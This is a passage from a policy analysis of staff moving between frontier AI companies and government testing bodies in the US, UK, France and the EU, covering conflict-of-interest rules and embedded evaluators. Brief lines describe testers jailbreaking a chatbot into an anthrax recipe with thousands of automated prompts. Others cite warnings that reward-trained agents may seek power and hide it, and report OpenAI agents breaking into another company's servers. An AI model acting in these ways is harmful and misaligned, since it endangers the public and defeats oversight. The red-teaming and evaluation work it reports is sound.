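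Anthropic's relations with the White House may also have improved. According to Stan, it signed a one-page safety accord with Trump, as did OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. A candidate with Burns's CV might therefore have fared better in October than in April, though nobody has tested this.

### Britain's approach

The British government has treated experience at an AI company as a reason to hire someone. According to The Star, the idea for UK AISI came out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff and has recruited from OpenAI and Google as well as universities and the intelligence agencies.

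Jade Leung is the clearest contrast with Burns. By May 2026 the former OpenAI manager was both Prime Minister Keir Starmer's AI adviser and UK AISI's chief technology officer. Under Trump, no American official who recently worked at a frontier company has had a comparable role in testing models.

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, is a technology investor who backed Anthropic early but did not work there. He sold his stake after joining the government to avoid a conflict of interest. He gave up a large gain by selling, since Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, a tiny fraction of its value when it listed its shares. The British government kept Hogarth and had the conflict removed, whereas the White House, if the Post is right, forced Burns out.

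The comparison is less fair for directors. Henry de Zoete became director of UK AISI in August 2026. He had advised the government on AI and helped set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. He had also founded Look After My Bills, a start-up that went through the accelerator Y Combinator in 2018, but he did not come from a frontier AI company. His predecessor, Adam Beaumont, was on loan from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and has since returned there.

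Britain's latest two directors resemble Fall and Raman more than Burns. Britain has put someone from a frontier company in charge of the technical work and people from government in charge of the whole institute. The US AI Safety Institute had a similar arrangement under Biden, where Christiano worked under Elizabeth Kelly, a lawyer. This arrangement has advantages, because a tie to a company would do the most harm in the director's job, and the technical chief most needs to know how models work.

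Britain also pays technical staff more than most civil servants. AISI's *Careers* page says they receive a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which they can spend as they like. The institute's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary only, so the allowance doesn't increase their pension. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but it has to follow the civil service's narrower rules for other jobs.

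Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. Many of them turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, according to The Star. Someone offered $2 million would be giving up at least nine-tenths of it. A government that pays so much less than the industry will attract people who care a lot about the work, but some of them call it a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. Some will presumably go back to the companies.

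The contrast with America is partly because the British government has had no public dispute with Anthropic like the Pentagon's, so it has not had to decide whether to trust someone from a company it was fighting. It might be less relaxed about Leung if OpenAI were suing it.

### Expertise and dependence

UK AISI's results are a good argument for hiring people who know the industry. In one test, its staff asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. They also got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's and Google's.

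Some people do this well without having worked for an AI company. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. But an office staffed only by new graduates and career civil servants would probably lack knowledge that people from the companies have, such as which tests a company has already run and which results worried its staff.

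The White House has been short of this knowledge. Axios wrote in June that Thomas Lind's departure for OpenAI would further deplete the administration's technical expertise. If an administration turned away people from AI companies while its own experts left for those companies, it would soon have very few people who understood the models.

The success against ChatGPT is also some evidence that former OpenAI employees at UK AISI have not made it lenient towards OpenAI. The evidence is weak, though, because companies benefit from strict tests whose results they can use to fix their models. UK AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so outsiders can't check whether it favours anyone when it decides what to publish.

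Governments depend on AI companies for access to models as well as for staff, and hiring from the companies does much less to secure that access. UK AISI employs people from OpenAI and Google but still does not learn how the companies train their best models, which they don't have to disclose. The institute attracts good researchers partly by promising them access to several models before release, so losing that access would make it harder to recruit as well as to test models.

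Removing Burns did not make CAISI less dependent on Anthropic, because a director with no ties to the company would still need its agreement to test its models. The US government as a whole has much more leverage over the company, as Lutnick's export controls showed. But Lutnick used a trade power that CAISI does not have, and threatening export controls is a clumsy way for a testing office to get a document or an extra week with a model.

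A legal right to examine models would make it easier for a government to hire from AI companies, because a company could no longer punish a strict tester by refusing access. The government would still have to worry about testers' friendships at their former companies, their shares in them and their hopes of going back, but it could deal with those one person at a time.

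## Can conflict-of-interest rules manage these moves?

Most conflict-of-interest rules allow people to move between government and AI companies, but limit which decisions an official may take part in while in office and whom a former official may lobby afterwards. These limits are quite different in the United States, Britain and the European Union.

### The American rules

The main American law on conflicts of interest in office is section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, a criminal statute. Officials break it if they take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The law also covers the finances of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, any organisation they serve as a director or employee, and any company they are negotiating with for a job. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

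The law covers an AI policy only if it counts as a "particular matter". A contract counts, and so does a rule aimed at a small, identifiable group of companies. A broad policy that affects a large and varied group, such as a change in income tax, does not. A testing standard for companies that build frontier AI models would probably count because there are so few of them, but a national plan to use AI in schools and hospitals probably would not.

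Ethics regulations add to the statute by generally requiring an official who has sent a company a CV to stay out of matters that affect it, even before any negotiation. But no rule covers an official who only hopes for a job one day, and that hope apparently made some patent examiners lenient. For a year, new arrivals should also stay out of matters in which their former employer is a party if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless their agency authorises them to take part. This rule would have applied to Collin Burns at CAISI.

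An agency can waive section 208 if it decides that an official's financial interest is too small to affect the integrity of their work. The test is looser for outside experts on federal advisory committees, where the agency only has to find that its need for the expert outweighs the conflict.

Many outside experts serve as special government employees, who do temporary work for up to 130 days in any 365-day period. They may be paid or unpaid and can usually keep a private job. Section 208 still applies to them, but several other ethics rules apply less strictly or not at all.

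Under Section 207, former officials may never contact the government on someone else's behalf to influence a specific contract, case or agreement they worked on personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years for matters of this kind that were only under their responsibility during their last year in government. Senior officials may not lobby their former agency about anything for one year after leaving, and cabinet secretaries and a few others must wait two years.

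These rules do not prevent a former official from taking the job or giving advice inside the company. Elizabeth Kelly presumably worked on the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 testing agreement with Anthropic. If so, she is permanently barred from lobbying the government about that agreement for Anthropic, but she can tell her colleagues there how a testing agency works, as long as she does not disclose its confidential information. Dan Driscoll cannot lobby his former department for a year, but a job at OpenAI that deals mostly with US allies is compatible with that restriction and fits his experience.

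Several presidents have added to these statutes by making their appointees sign an ethics pledge. Biden's pledge barred appointees from working on specific matters involving their former employers or clients for two years. It also doubled the one-year lobbying ban for senior appointees and, for a year after leaving, barred them from helping others with lobbying they could not do themselves. Trump revoked the order behind this pledge on 20 January 2025 and did not replace it that year. Losing the restriction on helping others lobby may matter most, because much of what a company gets from a former official is advice behind the scenes.

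Pledges are easy to revoke. In 2017 Trump made his appointees promise not to lobby their former agencies for five years, then released them from the promise just before leaving office in 2021.

### Britain and the European Union

Under Britain's business appointment rules, former ministers, civil servants and special advisers (political appointees who advise ministers) have to apply before they take certain outside jobs. The requirement lasts for two years after they leave, or one year for less senior civil servants. The answer may include a waiting period, a ban on lobbying the government or a reminder not to use privileged information.

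Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) handled applications from ministers and the most senior officials. It could publish its advice and criticise people who ignored it, but it could not stop them. In one of its last cases, it advised Rishi Sunak not to lobby the British government for Microsoft or Anthropic until July 2026, two years after he left office.

The government then abolished ACOBA. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards now deals with former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission with the most senior civil servants and special advisers. Departments decide most other cases, including those of ordinary staff at UK AISI. The government also said that ministers who seriously broke the rules would lose their severance pay. That penalty gives the rules some force, though a few months of a minister's pay is not much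 to someone joining an AI company.

The European Union has the strongest formal power to restrict these moves. Article 16 of its Staff Regulations requires officials to tell their institution about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work in their last three years and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution may attach conditions or forbid it. It should normally also ban senior officials from lobbying former colleagues for a year on matters those officials handled. The institution has 30 working days to decide, and if it does not reply, the official may take the job. The European Commission has rarely forbidden a job, and in 2022 the European Ombudsman asked it to do so more often when conditions would not be enough.

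Suppose a government tester who has spent two years examining OpenAI's models wants to start work there next month. An American tester generally could. A British tester might have to ask their department, which could tell them to wait. An official at the EU's AI Office could be forbidden to take the job.

### Matt Clifford

Matt Clifford, a venture capitalist, has held an unusual number of posts in British AI policy. He represented the prime minister in preparations for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, joined UK AISI's advisory board and led work on the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. According to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*, that plan resulted in a £500 million fund for British AI. From July 2022 he also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research.

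When Clifford became the prime minister's AI adviser in January 2025, the government set conditions to manage his conflicts of interest. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists about 40 companies he had invested in directly. He had to stay out of government purchasing decisions and could make no new investments in AI. He also had to sell his stake in Faculty, an AI company, for no more than it was worth when he signed the agreement, so he could not profit if government policy raised its value.

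These terms barely covered later jobs. For ten weeks after leaving, Clifford had to stay out of investment decisions at Entrepreneur First, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He also had to discuss any inside information with the department's most senior civil servant. The published terms set no waiting period before a job at an AI developer. He stepped down as adviser in 2025, according to The Stack, so the ten weeks had long passed when he joined Anthropic in September 2026.

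Clifford's job at Anthropic raised a conflict of interest because he planned to keep chairing ARIA. Chris McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Parliament that officials had learned of the job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Under these safeguards, Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and information he obtained at ARIA could not be used to benefit the company.

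Anthropic announced Matt Clifford's appointment on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called it "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 7 September Clifford said he would leave ARIA so that his new job did not distract from its work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. The facts fit both versions, as Stan (2026) points out in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, because a person can decide to leave when staying has become too unpleasant.

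Nobody has shown that ARIA favoured Anthropic, and five days was too short to learn whether the safeguards worked. But Clifford's new job was to manage Anthropic's relations with governments outside North America, including the one employing him. Even over a longer period, recusal at ARIA would have kept him out of its decisions about Anthropic but would not have covered meetings in which he represented Anthropic to ministers who also relied on him to run their research agency.

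The government could easily have avoided the conflict of interest by appointing a new chair when Clifford's first term at ARIA ended in August, the same month officials agreed the safeguards. Instead, officials approved an arrangement that the public learned about only when it learned about the job. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee's inquiry by letter, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), asked the government to publish its assessment and to say whether it would review the rules on moves to large technology companies.

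McDonald agreed that Clifford could stay under stricter terms until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during this period, and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford also had to stay out of decisions that could shape the AI sector in ways that gave Anthropic "a disproportionate benefit".

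That phrase is hard to apply at an agency that funds AI research. ARIA has a programme to make computing for AI much cheaper. Success would help every AI company, but Anthropic, one of the world's largest buyers of computing, would gain far more than a small start-up. Whether that gain is disproportionate depends on whether one compares Anthropic with OpenAI or with everyone else. The ban on partnerships was much clearer, but because of its own chair's job, ARIA lost the chance to work with a leading AI company for two months.

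Onwurah asked whether any conflict could be too great for recusal to manage. McDonald named no such conflict in his reply, but he asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the process.

### Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align advanced AI with human interests. METR later split off from it. He was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until he joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026).

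On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, while remaining a senior technical adviser at CAISI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he had also joined the company's board, but the Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer there. His more important post is on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a model's release until OpenAI has dealt with its safety concerns.

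At CAISI, Christiano recuses himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. The second recusal follows from the logic of section 208. As a director of the Foundation, he has to treat its finances like his own, and it owns a large stake in OpenAI. If CAISI found a serious danger in one of Google's models and Google delayed the release, OpenAI would gain.

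These terms deal with the obvious conflict, but they keep Christiano out of evaluating models, which is CAISI's main work. That is a serious loss for a very small office, because few people anywhere are as good at it as he is. He might still help with testing standards, but a standard that applied to a handful of frontier companies would also affect OpenAI, so section 208 would probably keep him out of that too. It is not clear how much useful work he could still do.

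Financial News gives two interpretations of the appointment. One is that Christiano could make OpenAI safer. The other is that OpenAI was trying to influence regulation, as part of a wider effort by AI companies to hire officials and spend more on politics.

The recusal makes the second interpretation less likely because it blocks the most direct way for Christiano to help the company at CAISI. He still knows how the government tests models, and he may have seen rivals' models before release. Confidentiality rules forbid him to pass on this information, but it would be hard to tell whether his knowledge affected a decision at OpenAI. OpenAI might also have wanted to benefit from his reputation, after its agents broke into another company's servers over the summer.

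If OpenAI appointed Christiano to reassure people, it chose someone who was unlikely to do so. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and added that these numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model. He thought AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become extremely fast. He also thought that training AI agents to maximize reward, as companies do, could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they were doing.

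Christiano said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI companies by behaviour they can verify from outside. In November he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He has therefore kept warning about the industry while on the board, but his warnings apply to all frontier companies, which makes them a weaker test of his independence from OpenAI. A better test would be whether the committee ever delays a model that OpenAI's executives want to release, though outsiders may not hear about a delay.

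The public could still benefit overall. The Safety and Security Committee can block a release, which CAISI cannot do, so an hour of Christiano's time may do more good at OpenAI than at CAISI. But that depends on his colleagues on the committee, and the government has lost much of his help whatever they decide.

### David Sacks

The White House dealt with David Sacks's conflicts of interest partly by granting waivers. As Trump's czar for AI and cryptocurrency, he was a special government employee, which allowed him to stay at Craft Ventures. He and the firm sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related investments, including at least $85 million of his own. The White House then gave him waivers for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and AI in June, reasoning that his remaining holdings were too small to affect his judgement.

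The waivers described much of what remained as percentages of his total investments, without giving dollar values. This makes it hard for the public to check the White House's reasoning, because 2% of a $5 million portfolio is $100,000, while 2% of a $1 billion portfolio is $20 million. A billionaire might not care about $20 million, but most people would want to know the amount before agreeing.

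In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. The conflict of interest is probably less serious than the second number makes it sound, because many of those companies are software firms that have added AI to their products, and a White House decision about frontier models might hardly affect them. Sacks's spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules and that the job had cost him money. Democrats in Congress, led by Elizabeth Warren, had also asked whether he had worked more than the 130 days allowed for a special government employee.

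Recusal would not have worked for Sacks, because an AI czar who stayed out of every decision that affected AI companies could not have done the job. The White House could have insisted that he sell everything, but stakes in private companies and venture funds are hard to sell quickly. Ian Hogarth's sale of his Anthropic shares when he joined the British government was simpler, though expensive for him. The White House's remaining choices were to accept the conflict or appoint someone else. A waiver is a reasonable way to accept a small conflict when an expert is hard to replace, but the government that wants the expert also decides whether the conflict is small.

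### What recusal leaves behind

Recusal works best when a conflict concerns one company and plenty of colleagues can take over. Suppose a testing office has six experts on biological weapons, each formerly at a different AI company. If each stays out of tests on their former employer's models, five experts remain for every test. If two instead accept terms like Christiano's and stay out of all evaluations, the office loses a third of its experts each time.

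Even a recusal that concerns one company can limit work on others. Someone who cannot work on Anthropic's models cannot easily work on a comparison that includes them, and there are so few frontier companies that most comparisons will include any given one.

Recusal also works less well for people in charge. A director who stays out of a decision about a former employer still sets the budget and promotes the people who make the decision, and they know where the director used to work. An independent deputy could take over the decision and report on it to someone outside the office, but a very small office may not have one.

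Finally, recusal applies to decisions, not to what people know. Clifford could leave the room when ARIA's board discussed Anthropic, but he would still know what ARIA was planning to fund and which problems its scientists thought they could solve. The rules forbid misusing such information, but it is very hard to catch anyone who does so quietly.

### Do cooling-off rules change who serves, or how they act?

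Marc Law and Cheryl Long studied cooling-off rules for American state utility commissioners in *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (2011). These commissioners decide what electricity and telephone companies may charge, and some states restrict the jobs they can take after leaving office. In those states, fewer commissioners went on to work in the private sector, but commissioners also had less expertise and served shorter terms than those elsewhere.

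This is what one would expect if some experts take government jobs partly for the jobs they can get afterward. The comparison does not prove that the laws caused the difference, because states that pass them may differ in other ways. For instance, a state might restrict its commissioners after a scandal, and the scandal itself might deter good candidates.

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found better evidence of cause and effect in a cluster of federal salaries just below the level at which such limits start. For most officials, the one-year ban on lobbying a former agency started at a basic salary of about $195,000 in 2025. People just below and just above that line do much the same work, so the cluster suggests that some officials are avoiding the ban. Kalmenovitz and his colleagues estimated that 32% of regulators in agencies with broad powers and frequent dealings with high-paying industries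 held their pay down for this reason. These regulators gave up about 5% of what they could have earned, or nearly $10,000 a year on a salary of $195,000.

Some regulators give up a lot to avoid this mild ban, which lets them take any job and only stops them from lobbying their old agency for a year. This suggests that employers value fresh contacts highly, as the research on lobbyists' fees also found. The regulators who avoided the ban also issued fewer rules, and the rules they did issue cost industry less, which fits the rent-seeking explanation.

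A salary threshold therefore tends to exclude the people it is most important to cover. It would probably also exclude most of CAISI's technical staff, because their basic pay is below it. They could join a company and contact their old colleagues the next day about anything except specific matters they had worked on or been responsible for.

For AI testers, a short, narrow cooling-off period seems more sensible than a long one. Tests change as models improve, so inside knowledge of upcoming tests would probably be of little use after two years. A tester's skills would also go out of date after two years away from the best models. Even a ban limited to companies whose models someone has tested could keep a good UK AISI tester from working at any leading company, because that person may have tested models from all of them.

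Paying people while they wait would make such a rule less of a deterrent. At UK AISI's top technical salary of £145,000, six months' pay would cost £72,500. If ten people on that salary left in a year, the total would be £725,000, or about 1% of the institute's budget. Offers from AI companies can be so large that this pay would not make up for the delay, but most companies would hold a job open for six months for someone they really wanted.

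### Evaluators inside the companies

Governments and the public can also get expert knowledge of AI companies without hiring anyone who has worked for them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started.

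Anthropic gives the six-person METR team laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as its own risk assessors, and encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). It can require METR to remove information in a few categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

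OpenAI's terms with its four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, are more restrictive and differ between groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people for four months to study whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work. But according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), it may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

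Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lays out the terms of its arrangement most fully. Transluce staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and covers computing costs, but Transluce accepts no payment. Apart from OpenAI's right to request redactions, the main limit is that Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious gap, since Dean Ball expects that the most important decisions about AI will increasingly be made while models are still internal.

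The Safety and Security Committee receives the unredacted findings. Christiano will therefore be able to read nonpublic results about unreleased OpenAI models, while his recusal keeps him from working on those models at CAISI. Transluce can appeal to the committee if it disagrees with OpenAI about access, so his position there could also matter to outside evaluators.

Transluce itself says that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Von Arx thought only two of the groups could really talk to employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo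 Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the limits might leave Apollo Research unable to reach a firm conclusion. Apollo had warned in September, in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that such programmes "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence on decisions.

Evaluators can also become too close to the company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the writer SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR was never independent enough to check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. METR's policy is to take donations and not to charge companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a great deal. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees,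 so the team at Anthropic is about a sixth of its staff, while Anthropic has thousands of employees.

Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because bank examiners work for a government that can punish the bank, whereas Anthropic could send METR away. The objection is right about legal power, but METR would be free to say publicly that it had been sent away, which would embarrass a company that sells itself on safety. METR has also published findings that a captured evaluator might have softened. According to NPR, METR's recent report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research worried many people in the field and led some to call for new regulation.

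A job offer might be a greater temptation than friendship. Anthropic thinks evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate, but an evaluator who owns none may still hope to be given some. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines a company offering an evaluator four times his salary, plus shares, in the middle of an evaluation. He objects that the employment check in AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators that Transluce uses, misses pending job offers, past consulting and recent employment. The standard also can't remove the worry that an evaluator who writes a harsh report will lose access next time.

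The same worry applies to whole organisations. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is good evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this makes its role look more like contract work than an outside check.

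American bank supervision already has a stricter rule for this problem than section 207. A senior examiner who has had lead responsibility for a bank for at least two months of their final year may not work for that bank, even as a consultant, for a year after leaving. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, but these are terms between a company and its evaluators rather than law. A legal ban on joining a company within a year of evaluating it would remove the most obvious temptation. METR and Apollo might then find it harder to recruit, since some of the people best able to examine a frontier model would want to keep the option of working on one.

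## Have these moves changed how AI is governed?

A move has changed how AI is governed only if some rule or decision would have been different without it. The amount of contact with policymakers is a poor measure of this, since a former official can attend forty meetings about a bill without affecting it, and someone else might change it with one phone call.

Suppose a draft rule dated 3 March requires AI companies to publish their test results. On 8 March an adviser who used to work for one of those companies sends the drafters a note asking them to drop the requirement, and the 12 March draft omits it. The note and its timing suggest that the adviser influenced the change. But if three companies' lobbyists had sent similar notes in February, or the minister had told the drafters on 5 March to cut anything controversial, the drafters would probably have dropped the requirement anyway. An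 investigator would also want to know whether any of the companies had given money to the minister's campaign.

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to work out why a particular decision was made. They list the possible explanations, work out what evidence each would have left, and look for it. For example, if an adviser's note arrived after a policy was changed, it can't explain the change, but an earlier arrival is only weak evidence that it does. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called this a hoop test. An email in which a drafter says that the note persuaded her would be strong evidence, and he called this kind of check a smoking-gun test. Not finding such an email would show little, since people often don't write such things down.

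### What have researchers measured?

Two groups of researchers have studied how AI companies influence policy, and neither found the revolving door to be among the most common methods. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024, mostly about the United States. They showed the experts a table of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

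Experts named agenda-setting (influencing what policymakers discuss) in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence through academics in 10 and companies' control of information in 9. The media came up in 7, as did the status that policymakers give to technical experts and famous executives. The revolving door ranked below all of these, so it came up in 6 at most.

This ranking may understate the importance of personnel moves because the categories overlap. If a former Senate aide takes old colleagues to dinner on behalf of an AI company, one expert might classify it as the revolving door and another as advocacy.

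Two of the experts said the revolving door was not yet a major issue in AI, while others expected it to become one when binding rules took effect. One reasoned that a company's survival might then depend on how an agency interpreted a single line of law, so people who knew the agency would be in great demand. The European Union, whose enforcement powers are only a few months old, is now the best place to check this prediction.

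One expert's example shows how easily people can see an effect that may not exist. In that example, a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had gone to work for Microsoft, and Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums in 2023. But the second was presumably Bill Gates, who had left Microsoft's board in 2020. If Gates counts for Microsoft, Google also had two representatives, because its chief executive and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt both attended.

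Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues use a strict definition of capture, which requires both industry influence and a result that harms the public interest.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, use a looser definition of capture, which includes lobbying, for example, whether or not it changed anything. They drew up a list of 27 "capture mechanisms" from earlier research, news reports and discussions among themselves, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances, of which 10 were cases of the revolving door: 6 in the United States, 3 in Britain and 1 in France. In four of the ten, an official still owned a stake in a company while in office.

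The revolving door appeared in 24% of the 25 articles the researchers collected themselves, but in only 5% of the 75 they took from a systematic search of Reuters. The first group came from a forum where the researchers shared articles about AI regulation, and people worried about capture will naturally share examples of it. The 5% is therefore the better estimate of how often the subject comes up in the news.

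Counting Reuters articles is a poor way to estimate how often the revolving door matters. Lobbying appeared in only 3% of them, though AI companies presumably lobby at least as often as they hire former officials. Reporters write about what is new and what they can find out, so they are more likely to cover a famous minister's new job than a routine meeting between a lobbyist and a civil servant. Most of the hires that matter may be too junior for Reuters to report. The search also covered only the months around three international AI summits, and only articles whose titles contained words such as "OpenAI", "Musk" or "antitrust".

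The researchers also had trouble agreeing on which mechanisms each article showed. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles, they had none in common. They settled these differences by discussion, but another team might have settled them differently.

Wei and colleagues counted experts' opinions, and Birhane and colleagues counted news reports. Neither method can measure an effect on rules, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge. Measuring that effect requires looking at particular decisions.

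### Cédric O and the EU's AI Act

Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed independently brought up Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. In April 2023 O became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral, the leading French AI company, and he advised it on public affairs until February 2024. These dates come from the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of O's sworn testimony to a parliamentary inquiry. While he was advising Mistral, the EU was negotiating the final text of its AI Act.

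France's position on the Act hardened over this period. In May 2022, when O was still in office and France chaired the EU's Council of ministers, France circulated a text that included duties for companies providing general-purpose AI. In November 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in arguing that these companies should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The comparison is imperfect because a country chairing the Council is supposed to seek a compromise, not just promote its own view. But the timing is at least consistent with O having had an influence.

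O told the inquiry that his positions had not changed at all. He said he had always thought Europe was too afraid of innovation, and that the rules he objected to had entered the talks only in September 2023. The European Parliament had already adopted binding duties for large models that June, though O may have been thinking of the later idea of stricter rules for models trained with more computing power. He also said he regretted the delay to the Act's rules on high-risk uses, including uses that affect children. His current company sells educational AI to parents, so the delay probably saves it money.

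Even if O's views really were the same throughout, Mistral could have gained by having him argue for them, since ministers are more likely to listen to someone they have worked with.

France has rules meant to prevent this. Former ministers need approval from an ethics authority, the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), for paid work at a company within three years of leaving office, and its conditions are binding. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) allowed O to set up a consultancy, through which he later held his Mistral shares. He could not lobby most of his former ministries until May 2025. He also had to wait three years after last serving with a minister before lobbying that minister.

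These conditions left large gaps. They did not mention the EU's institutions, where negotiators were writing the AI Act. They barred O from advising or investing in companies he had recently made official decisions about, but this did not apply to Mistral, which did not exist until a year after he left office. HATVP also suggested, but did not require, that he consult it before taking a client or a stake in the digital sector.

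The authority continued to approve his plans. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) let him join the board of Artefact, a digital consultancy, at the height of the AI Act talks. Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024) reported in June that the authority had opened a file on him. A month later, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024) let him join the board of Solocal, a digital services company, and HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) let him start his education company. All the approvals restricted lobbying, and none concerned Mistral.

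In February 2026 a member of parliament asked Jean Maïa, the authority's president, about a former digital minister who had become a shareholder and lobbyist for a well-known French AI company. Maïa replied that the case raised the question of whether the authority could enforce the conditions it sets, and that it had recently adopted a plan to better check that they are followed. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), he added that the authority forbids fewer than 10% of the moves it reviews and allows 75% with conditions.

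O still had one way to reach the French government. In September 2023, the government set up a national committee of experts to advise it on AI. A biography from the Prairie Institute, a French AI research centre, lists O as both a member of that committee and a co-founder of Mistral. HATVP's lobbying ban covered his private business, so it probably did not stop him from giving advice the government had asked for.

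The best argument that O made no difference is that Mistral hardly needed him. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, sat on the same committee as O. President Macron wanted France to have a strong AI company of its own, and the release of ChatGPT, six months after O left office, made this seem much more urgent. Germany and Italy took France's position without a former French minister to persuade them, and Germany had its own AI company, Aleph Alpha, to protect. Larger companies were lobbying too. One expert told Wei and colleagues that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023 were with the industry. Campaign money is an unlikely explanation, at least in France, where companies may not donate to politicians.

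There is strong evidence that O worked to advance Mistral's interests, but only weak evidence that he changed France's position. The evidence that he changed the Act is weaker still, because France, Germany and Italy lost the main argument. The final Act imposes binding duties on general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful. It gives open-source models lighter duties, which suited Mistral, but many other companies and researchers had also asked for that. Drafts of the French position from autumn 2023, together with any messages between O and the officials who wrote them, could greatly strengthen the claim that he influenced it or refute that claim.

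### RAND and Biden's executive order

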